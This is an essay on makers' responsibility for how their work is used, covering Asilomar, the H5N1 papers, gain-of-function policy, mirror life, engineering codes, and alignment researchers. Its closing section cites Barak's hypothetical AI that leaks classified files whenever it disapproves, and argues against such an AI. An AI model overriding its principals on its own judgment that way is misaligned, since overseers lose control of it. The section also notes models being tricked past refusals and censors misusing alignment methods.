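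An engineer who wants to set conditions has the most bargaining power before she signs a contract or while the company still needs her to finish the work. She should ask for a commitment she can check. A promise not to sell to abusive police forces is worth little unless she, or somebody independent, can see the customer list and has the right to stop work if the company breaks the promise. She also needs to decide what she will do if the company refuses, because managers can prolong the discussion until the product ships.

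Leaving makes more sense if she cannot change the sale and her own work would make the harm worse. Because leaving silently may only create a vacancy, she should find out beforehand, preferably from a lawyer, what her contract lets her say. She should also know how long she can manage without a salary. If she is the only person who understands what the camera can do, she should send a written warning to someone who can act on it before she gives up her access.

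It is better for engineers to decide early, while nothing urgent is happening, when they would refuse, leave or set conditions. Forty years after he left Los Alamos, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people's ideas of morality "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts".

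## How life scientists restricted their own research

Rotblat stopped his work alone and could not tell his colleagues why. In 1974 a group of American biologists publicly stopped some of their own experiments together, before the work had hurt anyone. Scientists have since tried to do the same with research on bird flu and on a kind of organism that nobody can make yet. In outline, someone notices a risk, researchers pause, they or others assess the danger and write rules, and public bodies take over some of the control.

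### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some of the DNA he used came from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be sure his staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who saw viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

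By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and its president turned to Berg. Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues responded with a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in which they asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for care in work with other animal DNA.

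They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile experiments. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the people best able to do the work were restricting themselves. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

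### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists met for four days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few other outsiders recalls that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

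Participants at the Asilomar conference decided, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
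| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Anything that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

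The scientists thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

Using weakened bacteria was the most useful idea to come out of the meeting. The NIH guidelines of July 1976 required some experiments to use a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a one-millilitre spill. About 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill, so volume mattered and laboratories still needed physical barriers.

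The scientists at Asilomar called their classifications provisional, and the NIH guidelines included a way to amend them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. But nobody had evidence in 1974 that the dangers were minimal, and having time to think was worth the delay of about seven months between the letter and the meeting.

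Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a ban on recombinant DNA research that would have covered Harvard and MIT. A commission of residents studied the question for six months and recommended making the NIH guidelines a city ordinance, and the council did so. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after biologists lobbied him. Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal for a national commission, like the one for atomic energy, failed in a House committee, and Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA. The guidelines worked largely because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding.

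### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants were worried about weapons, but they feared an alarmist overreaction and said the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. The convention could not prevent weapons work, however, because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Leaving weapons out probably made it easier to agree on laboratory safety, but the first rules for the technology therefore dealt with accidents and not misuse.

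Critics also objected that scientists were deciding what risks other people should bear. A submission to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) stated that "those at risk must be involved in making the choice". That seems right when a risk extends beyond laboratory staff. In Cambridge, residents ended up adopting the scientists' own rules, although scientists often fear that the public will panic.

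### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, although some scientists thought mild cases had gone uncounted. The virus did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people.

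The NIH had funded both groups. It had recommended research on flu transmission in 2006, and *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* calls that a missed opportunity to discuss what would happen if the research succeeded. By the time the wider debate began, the experiments were finished and *Science* and *Nature* had the manuscripts.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board, which had no legal power over the journals, recommended publishing the papers without the details that would help someone misuse them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this type of research. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the board's chair had promoted the idea together, according to a report cited in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

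Both teams then revised their papers and supplied more data. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12–6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific clarification. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the information would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, while the benefits would come slowly because existing surveillance could not detect such a virus in time.

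The board's members had read the same manuscript, questioned its authors and consulted security experts, but they still disagreed about what a reader could do with it. They agreed that there should be a way to share sensitive results only with people who had a good reason to see them. No such system existed, and the journals published both papers in full in May and June.

The researchers extended their pause to a year and ended it in January 2013, before the United States had finished its new funding rules. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Kawaoka had to wait for those rules, but Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the work that the NIH did not fund. In their letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and their colleagues wrote that because such a virus might emerge in nature, "the benefits of this work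 outweigh the risks".

The danger of a natural pandemic does not by itself show that the research is worth doing. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that nature will produce a pandemic virus of this kind in the next 20 years, and that the research would reduce the chance of a pandemic to 0.9 per cent. The research is worth doing if accidents and misuse add a risk of 0.02 per cent, but not if they add 0.5 per cent. The researchers therefore needed an estimate of the risk they were adding. The biologist Richard Ebright complained that nobody independent had made one, and a *Nature* editorial also regretted the lack of an independent analysis.

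### From a pause to a ban

In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 research. The first was that natural evolution must be able to produce the virus. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers this condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it does almost nothing to protect people, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

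In 2014 government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved making a virus more dangerous, but they showed that even the country's leading laboratories had accidents. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential and that such analyses were difficult to do accurately. Their claim about the difficulty is hard to reconcile with their declaration 18 months earlier that the benefits outweighed the risks.

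The government then took over the pause.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused funding for research expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals |
| December 2017 | Replaced the pause with a framework under which the health department, rather than the NIH alone, reviewed risky proposals |
| May 2024 | Issued a broader policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
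| 5 May 2025 | Ordered a replacement for that policy and a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| 20 July 2026 | Banned federal funding for such research |

"Gain-of-function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and Epstein thinks this ambiguity confused the debate for a decade. He also criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. The policy never took effect, because President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the day before the policy was due to start. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared to follow it. The order required a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took 441 days.

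The rules now in force, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ban federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. If a project might fall under the ban, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it, and the reviewers must have no conflicts of interest. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

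Researchers still make the first judgement, since each applicant must state in writing whether the ban might apply. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The rules do not ban privately funded work, and the government says such a ban would need new legislation. The 2025 suspension continues until the review system is running and agencies have issued their guidance, which is due in mid-November.

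Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September that the suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the new policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. An officer of the American microbiologists' society said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

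The guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting may soon be dropped too. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The agency wants to reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their immune defences, and that the natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack it. They said nobody should make one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University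 of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell.

Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so the warning came before anyone had a finished experiment to defend or a product to sell. The No Blue Sky principle also applies unusually clearly to mirror life. Ordinary bacteria cannot evolve into their mirror images, so preparing for a natural outbreak could not justify studying mirror bacteria.

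Adamala was among about 300 people who met at Asilomar in February 2025, on the original conference's fiftieth anniversary (Michigan Public, 2025). Biological weapons were on the programme this time, but the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* describes a meeting with too many subjects for a single, focused debate like the one in 1975.

The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned it by law, and that scientists disagreed about a ban. Any ban would need careful limits. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror molecules are not alive and could lead to better medicines. A ban on all mirror chemistry would lose those benefits, but a ban only on the finished organism would let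 researchers complete nearly every step towards it, making it easier for one reckless laboratory to finish the work.

### Why Asilomar held better

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1, 2012 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When scientists paused** | Before most of the risky experiments | After the experiments, with papers ready to publish | Perhaps decades before anyone can do it |
| **Laboratories** | Few enough for the leading scientists to meet | Few, but publication would inform many more | None able to make one yet |
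| **Funders' leverage** | Strong, since the NIH paid for most US work | Partial, since some work had other funding | A federal funding ban, but not for private money |
| **Who judged the benefits** | Researchers, then an NIH committee | Mostly researchers and their funders | Scientists, including some who gave up the goal, then the US government |

Timing probably mattered most. Fouchier and Kawaoka would have given up the full publication of work they had already done, whereas someone who has not started an experiment gives up only a plan. The number of laboratories explains less, since few groups worked on H5N1 transmission either, and they all seem to have kept to their pause. The difference was that publication would pass their methods to other people. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, trusted both teams but worried about terrorists and about universities and vaccine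 companies with weaker safety measures.

The problem at Asilomar was also easier than the one raised by the H5N1 papers. Participants mostly agreed that the research should continue and asked how to do it safely, so better laboratories and weaker bacteria could settle much of the disagreement. Such precautions cannot contain information once it is published. The NIH could relax its guidelines when the danger turned out to be small, but nobody could withdraw the H5N1 results after publication if the six dissenters turned out to be right.

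Commercial interests would make Asilomar harder to repeat today. The South Seattle Emerald points out that after the Bayh–Dole Act, a later American law, venture capitalists invested heavily in biotechnology and researchers stopped discussing their work openly in case a competitor beat them to a result. A pause is riskier when a rival company might use it to win a patent, and a company that does not need government grants can ignore the rules attached to them.

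### Whether researchers can judge their own field

Life scientists have a good record of noticing danger. Pollack, Berg and Adamala all saw risks that hardly anyone outside their fields could have seen, and Berg and Adamala gave up work of their own. Researchers are also well placed to identify effective precautions. Outsiders are unlikely to have thought of breeding bacteria that die outside the laboratory.

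Life scientists are much less reliable on whether the benefits of their research justify the risk. Kawaoka may have been sincere when he argued in 2012 that stopping would be irresponsible, but his career depended on the answer. The campaign group GMWatch quoted Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of science policy, as saying that scientists typically do not think they are open to the influences that affect public officials. That may be why the flu researchers saw no problem with declaring their own moratorium a success.

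Giving the decision to someone else does not guarantee a better one. The biosecurity board was more independent than the authors, yet it reversed its advice within months and then split. The government that suspended the tuberculosis projects had no stake in them, but it seems to have poorly understood which research was dangerous. An outside panel should therefore hear from the researchers before it votes. It should also include people who, like the residents of Cambridge, would bear the risk without gaining from the research.

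Researchers who pause their work should also say in advance what must happen before they resume, and who will check that it has. The signers of the Berg letter came closer to this by tying their pause to evaluating the hazards or finding ways to contain them, and by asking the NIH to oversee that work. The flu researchers set a 60-day period but no conditions for resuming, so a year later they could decide for themselves that they had waited long enough.

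## What engineering codes and oaths require and achieve

A professional code is broader than the Berg letter because it sets duties for everyone in an occupation, whatever they build. Engineers have been writing such codes for more than a century, though the early codes had little to do with the public.

### From the client to the public

*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reprints several early American codes. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code required an engineer to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as "his first professional obligation". It also required him to try to remedy dangerous defects, but he had to report them to the client or employer and keep technical criticism out of the newspapers. The six rules that the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted in 1914 required members to serve each client as "a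 faithful agent or trustee" and barred them from undercutting one another's fees. None of the rules mentioned the public, and according to ASCE (2007) that was a matter for personal honour.

As early as 1924, the American Association of Engineers' code required members to regard their duty to the public welfare "as paramount to all other obligations" and to avoid any enterprise "inimical to the public welfare". The second rule would cover a good deal of what others do with engineers' work, but the code had little influence.

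The larger societies moved more slowly. In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted a creed in which members pledged to put "the public welfare above all other considerations". ASCE did not require its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" until 1976. By then, according to ASCE (2011), scandals had shaken public confidence in engineers, and the Justice Department was threatening to sue the society over other parts of its code. In 1990 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) still used weaker wording, under which members accepted responsibility for making decisions "consistent with the safety, health and welfare of the public", but its present code uses "hold paramount".

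### Whether the duty covers later users

The phrase "hold paramount" is broad enough to cover almost any harm. For example, if secret police use a drone camera to find and arrest a protester, they have plainly damaged her welfare. But the detailed rules matter more to an engineer deciding what to do, and these differ between NSPE, IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, whose current code is ACM (2018).

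| Situation | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is unsafe | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Promptly disclose the danger | Report the risk, and consider whistleblowing if leaders do nothing |
| Later users may misuse a sound product | No specific rule | No specific rule, but help society understand what the technology can do | Guard against misuse, and perhaps do not build the product |
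| The product is already in use | No specific rule | No specific rule | Monitor systems that become part of society's infrastructure |

NSPE's rules help an engineer whose manager wants to open a weak bridge much more than one whose product works perfectly for a customer who uses it to do harm. IEEE members at least have to explain the "societal implications" of new technologies, including intelligent systems, which is close to what Bronowski wanted from scientists.

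ACM's code comes closest to rejecting the handover defence. Under the code, members should consider whether people will use their work "in socially responsible ways". Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Don Gotterbarn led the drafting, and the other drafters included Davis, as well as Wolf and Miller, who helped devise the five-feature test for general-purpose software. Gotterbarn was blunter in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). He said programmers should ask whether they ought to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that under the code they should not.

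Some misuse of nearly every popular product is predictable, and the phrase "may be" does not help a seller of tracking devices decide how much use by stalkers is too much.

ACM also published an invented case about a web host called Rogue, which promised its customers service "no matter what" and refused to act against those who spread malware. Security companies and government bodies wrote a worm to destroy the malicious services. In its analysis, ACM accepts this as a last resort, provided that the worm's creators take care to protect Rogue's innocent customers. Using a worm goes well beyond the open refusal that Bronowski recommended. In the real 2008 case behind the story, the host's internet supplier disconnected it, which seems a much safer remedy.

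### A code as an agreement among engineers

Davis thinks codes matter because they let an engineer resist pressure she could not resist alone. He and Luegenbiehl illustrate this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously advised against launching the next morning because seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed. The Space Center pressed the company to reconsider, and Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund then approved the launch. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

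Without a code, Lund could have objected only as an individual, and his company could have treated his qualms as a personal weakness. If the company threatened to replace him, a code would have let him give Davis's answer, that no ethical engineer would agree. Because every engineer benefits from being able to say this, Luegenbiehl and Davis think it was unfair of Lund to make an exception for himself, even if he had never joined a society or promised anything. They admit that the argument depends on engineers generally following the code. If engineers ignored it, Lund would have had only his private judgement.

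This condition is harder to meet when a code covers what others do with engineers' work. Nearly all engineers agree that nobody should approve a rocket she expects to explode, but they disagree about building weapons or selling face recognition to the police, and a code can't make them agree.

The word "public" is also unclear. Luegenbiehl and Davis are not sure it covered even the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. If it means everyone equally, hardly any danger counts, because few threaten everybody, but if it means anyone at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane or a mountain tunnel. They conclude that the word must refer to people who share some relevant feature. One plausible feature is being unable to see or avoid the danger, which would include a protester in a foreign city, but the drafters of a code would need to specify it.

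The law also limits what engineers can agree on. NSPE once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 (NSPE, 2026). Refusing to build something dangerous differs from refusing to compete on price, but a society whose members include rival firms should take legal advice before listing forbidden work.

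A common objection is that most people who build software and AI belong to no licensed profession. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues that AI development lacks medicine's common aims, long-established norms and means of holding practitioners to account. Davis's theory partly answers the objection, because it holds that a profession needs a shared practice of serving some ideal but not a licence. Most American engineers have no licence either. But AI workers would still have to show that they have such a practice, and the thousands of Google employees who opposed Project Maven agreed only about one contract.

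The agreement also doesn't cover the AI agents that now write much of the code. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 files of instructions that developers had written for coding agents. It found some concrete ethical rules, but these mainly concerned the people making the software, such as developers and maintainers, rather than its users. The study did not test whether the agents followed the instructions. An engineer who follows the ACM code herself may therefore be directing agents that have no instructions about misuse.

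### Oaths

An oath is shorter and more personal than a code. In 1999 Joseph Rotblat proposed one for scientists in the journal *Science*, using a pledge that the student branch of Pugwash had started in the United States. In the pledge, as quoted by the biologist Lewis Wolpert, signers promise to work for a world where people use science and technology responsibly, not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act.

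The promise to avoid intended harm would have ruled out very little of the work that makers later regretted. Galston was trying to make soybeans flower, and Kalashnikov wanted to defend his country. The promise to think first is more useful, though it doesn't limit what a signer can build.

Similar proposals for AI keep appearing. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, published in TIME, suggests a "Hinton Oath", named after Geoffrey Hinton. The theologian Lyndon Drake is developing an Oxford AI Oath. *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026) describes it as a framework for humanity's use of AI, so it is not only for engineers. An older survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, cited in *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet*, found 15 or 16 oaths already proposed or in use for scientists or engineers.

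Experiments suggest that oaths have some effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that people who took an honesty oath cheated slightly less. The overall odds ratio was about 0.79, which would reduce the share of people cheating from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. In one of the studies, however, the oath made people more dishonest. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that an oath reduced lying among future managers only when the lies hurt someone else, which is encouraging for engineers' oaths. But the people in these experiments had just taken the oath, while an engineer who pledges at 22 may not face a difficult contract until she is 40 and has a mortgage.

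### Whether reading a code changes decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas that programmers had described online or that had been in the news.

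The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid a car's pollution during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 with the code and 21 of the 56 without it were willing to write such software.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect of codes, because the groups were small and the comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards. In the situation about collecting users' data, 28 per cent of the students with the code chose the first of the two options, against 44 per cent of those without it. Among the professionals, the figures were 31 and 39 per cent. These gaps may be due to chance, which a larger study could test. Few of the situations concerned downstream use. Participants also faced no boss and no threat of dismissal,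 so the experiment could not test Davis's claim that a code helps people resist pressure.

Earlier studies of codes in other fields had mixed results. One study, cited by McNamara and colleagues, found that codes had little effect on computer misuse by information-systems staff, while a tendency to deny responsibility had a greater effect. No replication of the 2018 experiment seems to have been published.

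The study's most promising result was accidental. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Those 19 may have been more conscientious to begin with. Even so, a teacher could reasonably spend an hour on the Volkswagen case rather than reading out the code of ethics.

### Enforcement

Engineering societies rarely punish anyone for breaking their codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis thought violators usually faced only a bad conscience and the disapproval of people who knew what they had done. The societies have since tried to do more. In 2021 IEEE introduced a new process for reporting and sanctioning misconduct, and ACM may act against members whom others report. But a programmer who loses her ACM membership can still work as a programmer.

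Licensing gives a profession more power. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. ETHW's *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society* mentions that Missouri prosecuted the structural engineers. They lost their licences in the state. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) wants to require a licence to build commercial AI products and let the new profession set and enforce its own standards. That could give AI engineers the backing Lund had. However, the hotel engineers lost their licences over a defective structure. A licensing board would find it much harder to discipline an engineer over a camera that works, unless the board's rules prohibited work for certain customers.

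Codes can also require engineers to risk their jobs by speaking out. In the Volkswagen case, software engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. NSPE's rule would have required that step if life or property was in danger, but the society could not have given them their jobs back if they had been fired.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful AI models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns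 inside the company.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover an engineer's worry about a lawful military use of her company's model. SB 53 does not protect the engineer on the drone contract either, because her company makes cameras. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but selling a camera to a brutal police force may be legal.

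### What a useful code would contain

To help that engineer, a code would have to settle several things that the present ones leave open:

- whether "the public" includes people in other countries
- whether members must act on harm by customers and later users when the product itself works properly
- how much evidence of likely misuse obliges a member to act
- whom she should tell first, and which outside body she should tell if her employer ignores her
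- what work members will refuse, whoever the customer is
- who watches how people use the product after its release
- how the society will support a member who loses her job, and what it will do to one who breaks the rules

A rule for her case might require members to find out who will use a system that can follow individuals before they work on it. If a buyer has a record of arresting peaceful critics, members would have to object in writing and do no work for that sale. Engineers would argue about what counts as a record, and some would leave the society over it. But she could show the rule to the drone company before signing her contract, and if the company turned to another contractor, he could do the same.

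## Judging alignment researchers who leave misuse and legitimacy to governance

Alignment researchers have no code with rules like these. Many of them work on making AI follow its operators' intentions and leave misuse and legitimacy to governance. They are unusual among makers because they produce methods for making a technology obey.

### The case for dividing the work

This division usually comes from Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. His definition concerns an AI's motives rather than its knowledge, so an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. He wanted a separate name for the problem of getting those motives right, and he said that a broader definition would also be defensible. He did not claim that solving this problem is all researchers owe, so anyone who uses his definition as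 an excuse for leaving the rest to governance needs further arguments.

One argument is that people solve problems faster by dividing them. A team that had to agree on a theory of justice before it could study deception in neural networks would publish little. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids a richer definition of solving the problem because he finds it unclear and needlessly ambitious. He thinks it soon leads people to ask how to build an AI they would happily give unlimited power.

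*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for Google DeepMind, divides the work in a similar way. It covers misalignment and misuse by a model's users but leaves out "structural risks", which are harms that arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and that changing one person's behaviour or one system couldn't have prevented. Reducing these risks often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply.

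Engineers also lack a mandate to choose society's goals. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that decisions about how governments use AI should come from "the democratic process, not AI labs". He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he would not want an AI that leaked classified files whenever it disapproved of them. Such an AI would have too little information to judge the situation, and its makers would have given themselves a power that nobody voted to give them.

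Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if a sufficiently powerful AI system set out to disempower humanity, institutions could do little about it after its release. Misuse depends much more on things institutions can influence, such as who has access to a system and who monitors them. So it makes sense for technical researchers to start with the danger governments are least able to handle. Governments also need the technical work, because a law requiring models to refuse to design pathogens is useless if nobody knows how to train a model to refuse.

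These are good reasons to specialise in alignment, but they don't show that a specialist has nothing else to do. Neither Barak nor Shah and colleagues claim that they do, and Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture".

### Foresight

Alignment researchers can hardly say that nobody foresaw misuse. In 2022, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledged that its method of training a model to follow written principles could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

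Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that censors are already using alignment methods. China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw one Chinese model replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Ball and Hackemann also say that Elon Musk had his company's Grok model changed to fit his political views, apparently by editing the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. Editing those instructions takes almost no expertise, so researchers did not have to invent anything advanced first.

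Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are concerned with future systems that could outperform people at every kind of intellectual work. A dictator could not rely on such a system to carry out a long plan if its behaviour were unpredictable. Alignment techniques make it predictable and useful to everyone, including him. The worst result might be partial success, in which a system follows instructions well enough to be dangerous but is easily tricked into doing what it would otherwise refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that all this is speculative. A researcher may therefore be excused for misjudging how likely a catastrophe was, but not for failing to consider that governments and companies might misuse her methods.

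### The user's choice and the general tool

People who misuse aligned AI would usually do so freely, but on Zimmerman's view that does not by itself reduce the researcher's responsibility for what she could foresee. Aligned AI also removes the choices of the people it replaces. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he notes that East Germany needed 1 per cent of its population as informants, in addition to its full-time secret police. Human officials can leak, resign or refuse. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many human agents refused when people asked them to cheat. A researcher who says that the final decision belongs to a human being should also consider that AI would replace thousands of officials who could have refused.

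The excuse that a piece of work has many possible uses is stronger for a researcher who publishes a training method than for one who adapts a model. The method is a little like steel, because its inventor does not know who will use it or for what. It can help a hospital's chatbot as well as a censor's. But she cannot take it back once it is published, and she has more choice than a steelmaker about what to work on.

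Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare how directly several kinds of research enable misuse. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait such as honesty, and whoever controls the model can push the trait in either direction. Robustness research enables misuse less directly, because it tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone feeds it misleading inputs. They also distinguish an AI that keeps adopting its operators' current goals from one whose goals match theirs only at the start. The first is easier to misuse, while the second may become misaligned when its operators change their minds.

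Researchers could in theory avoid the problem by aligning AI with the interests of everyone it affects, but anyone who controls the model can retrain it. *The problem with the word alignment* also questions whether researchers can fully separate the technical problem of giving an AI values from the choice of which values to give it.

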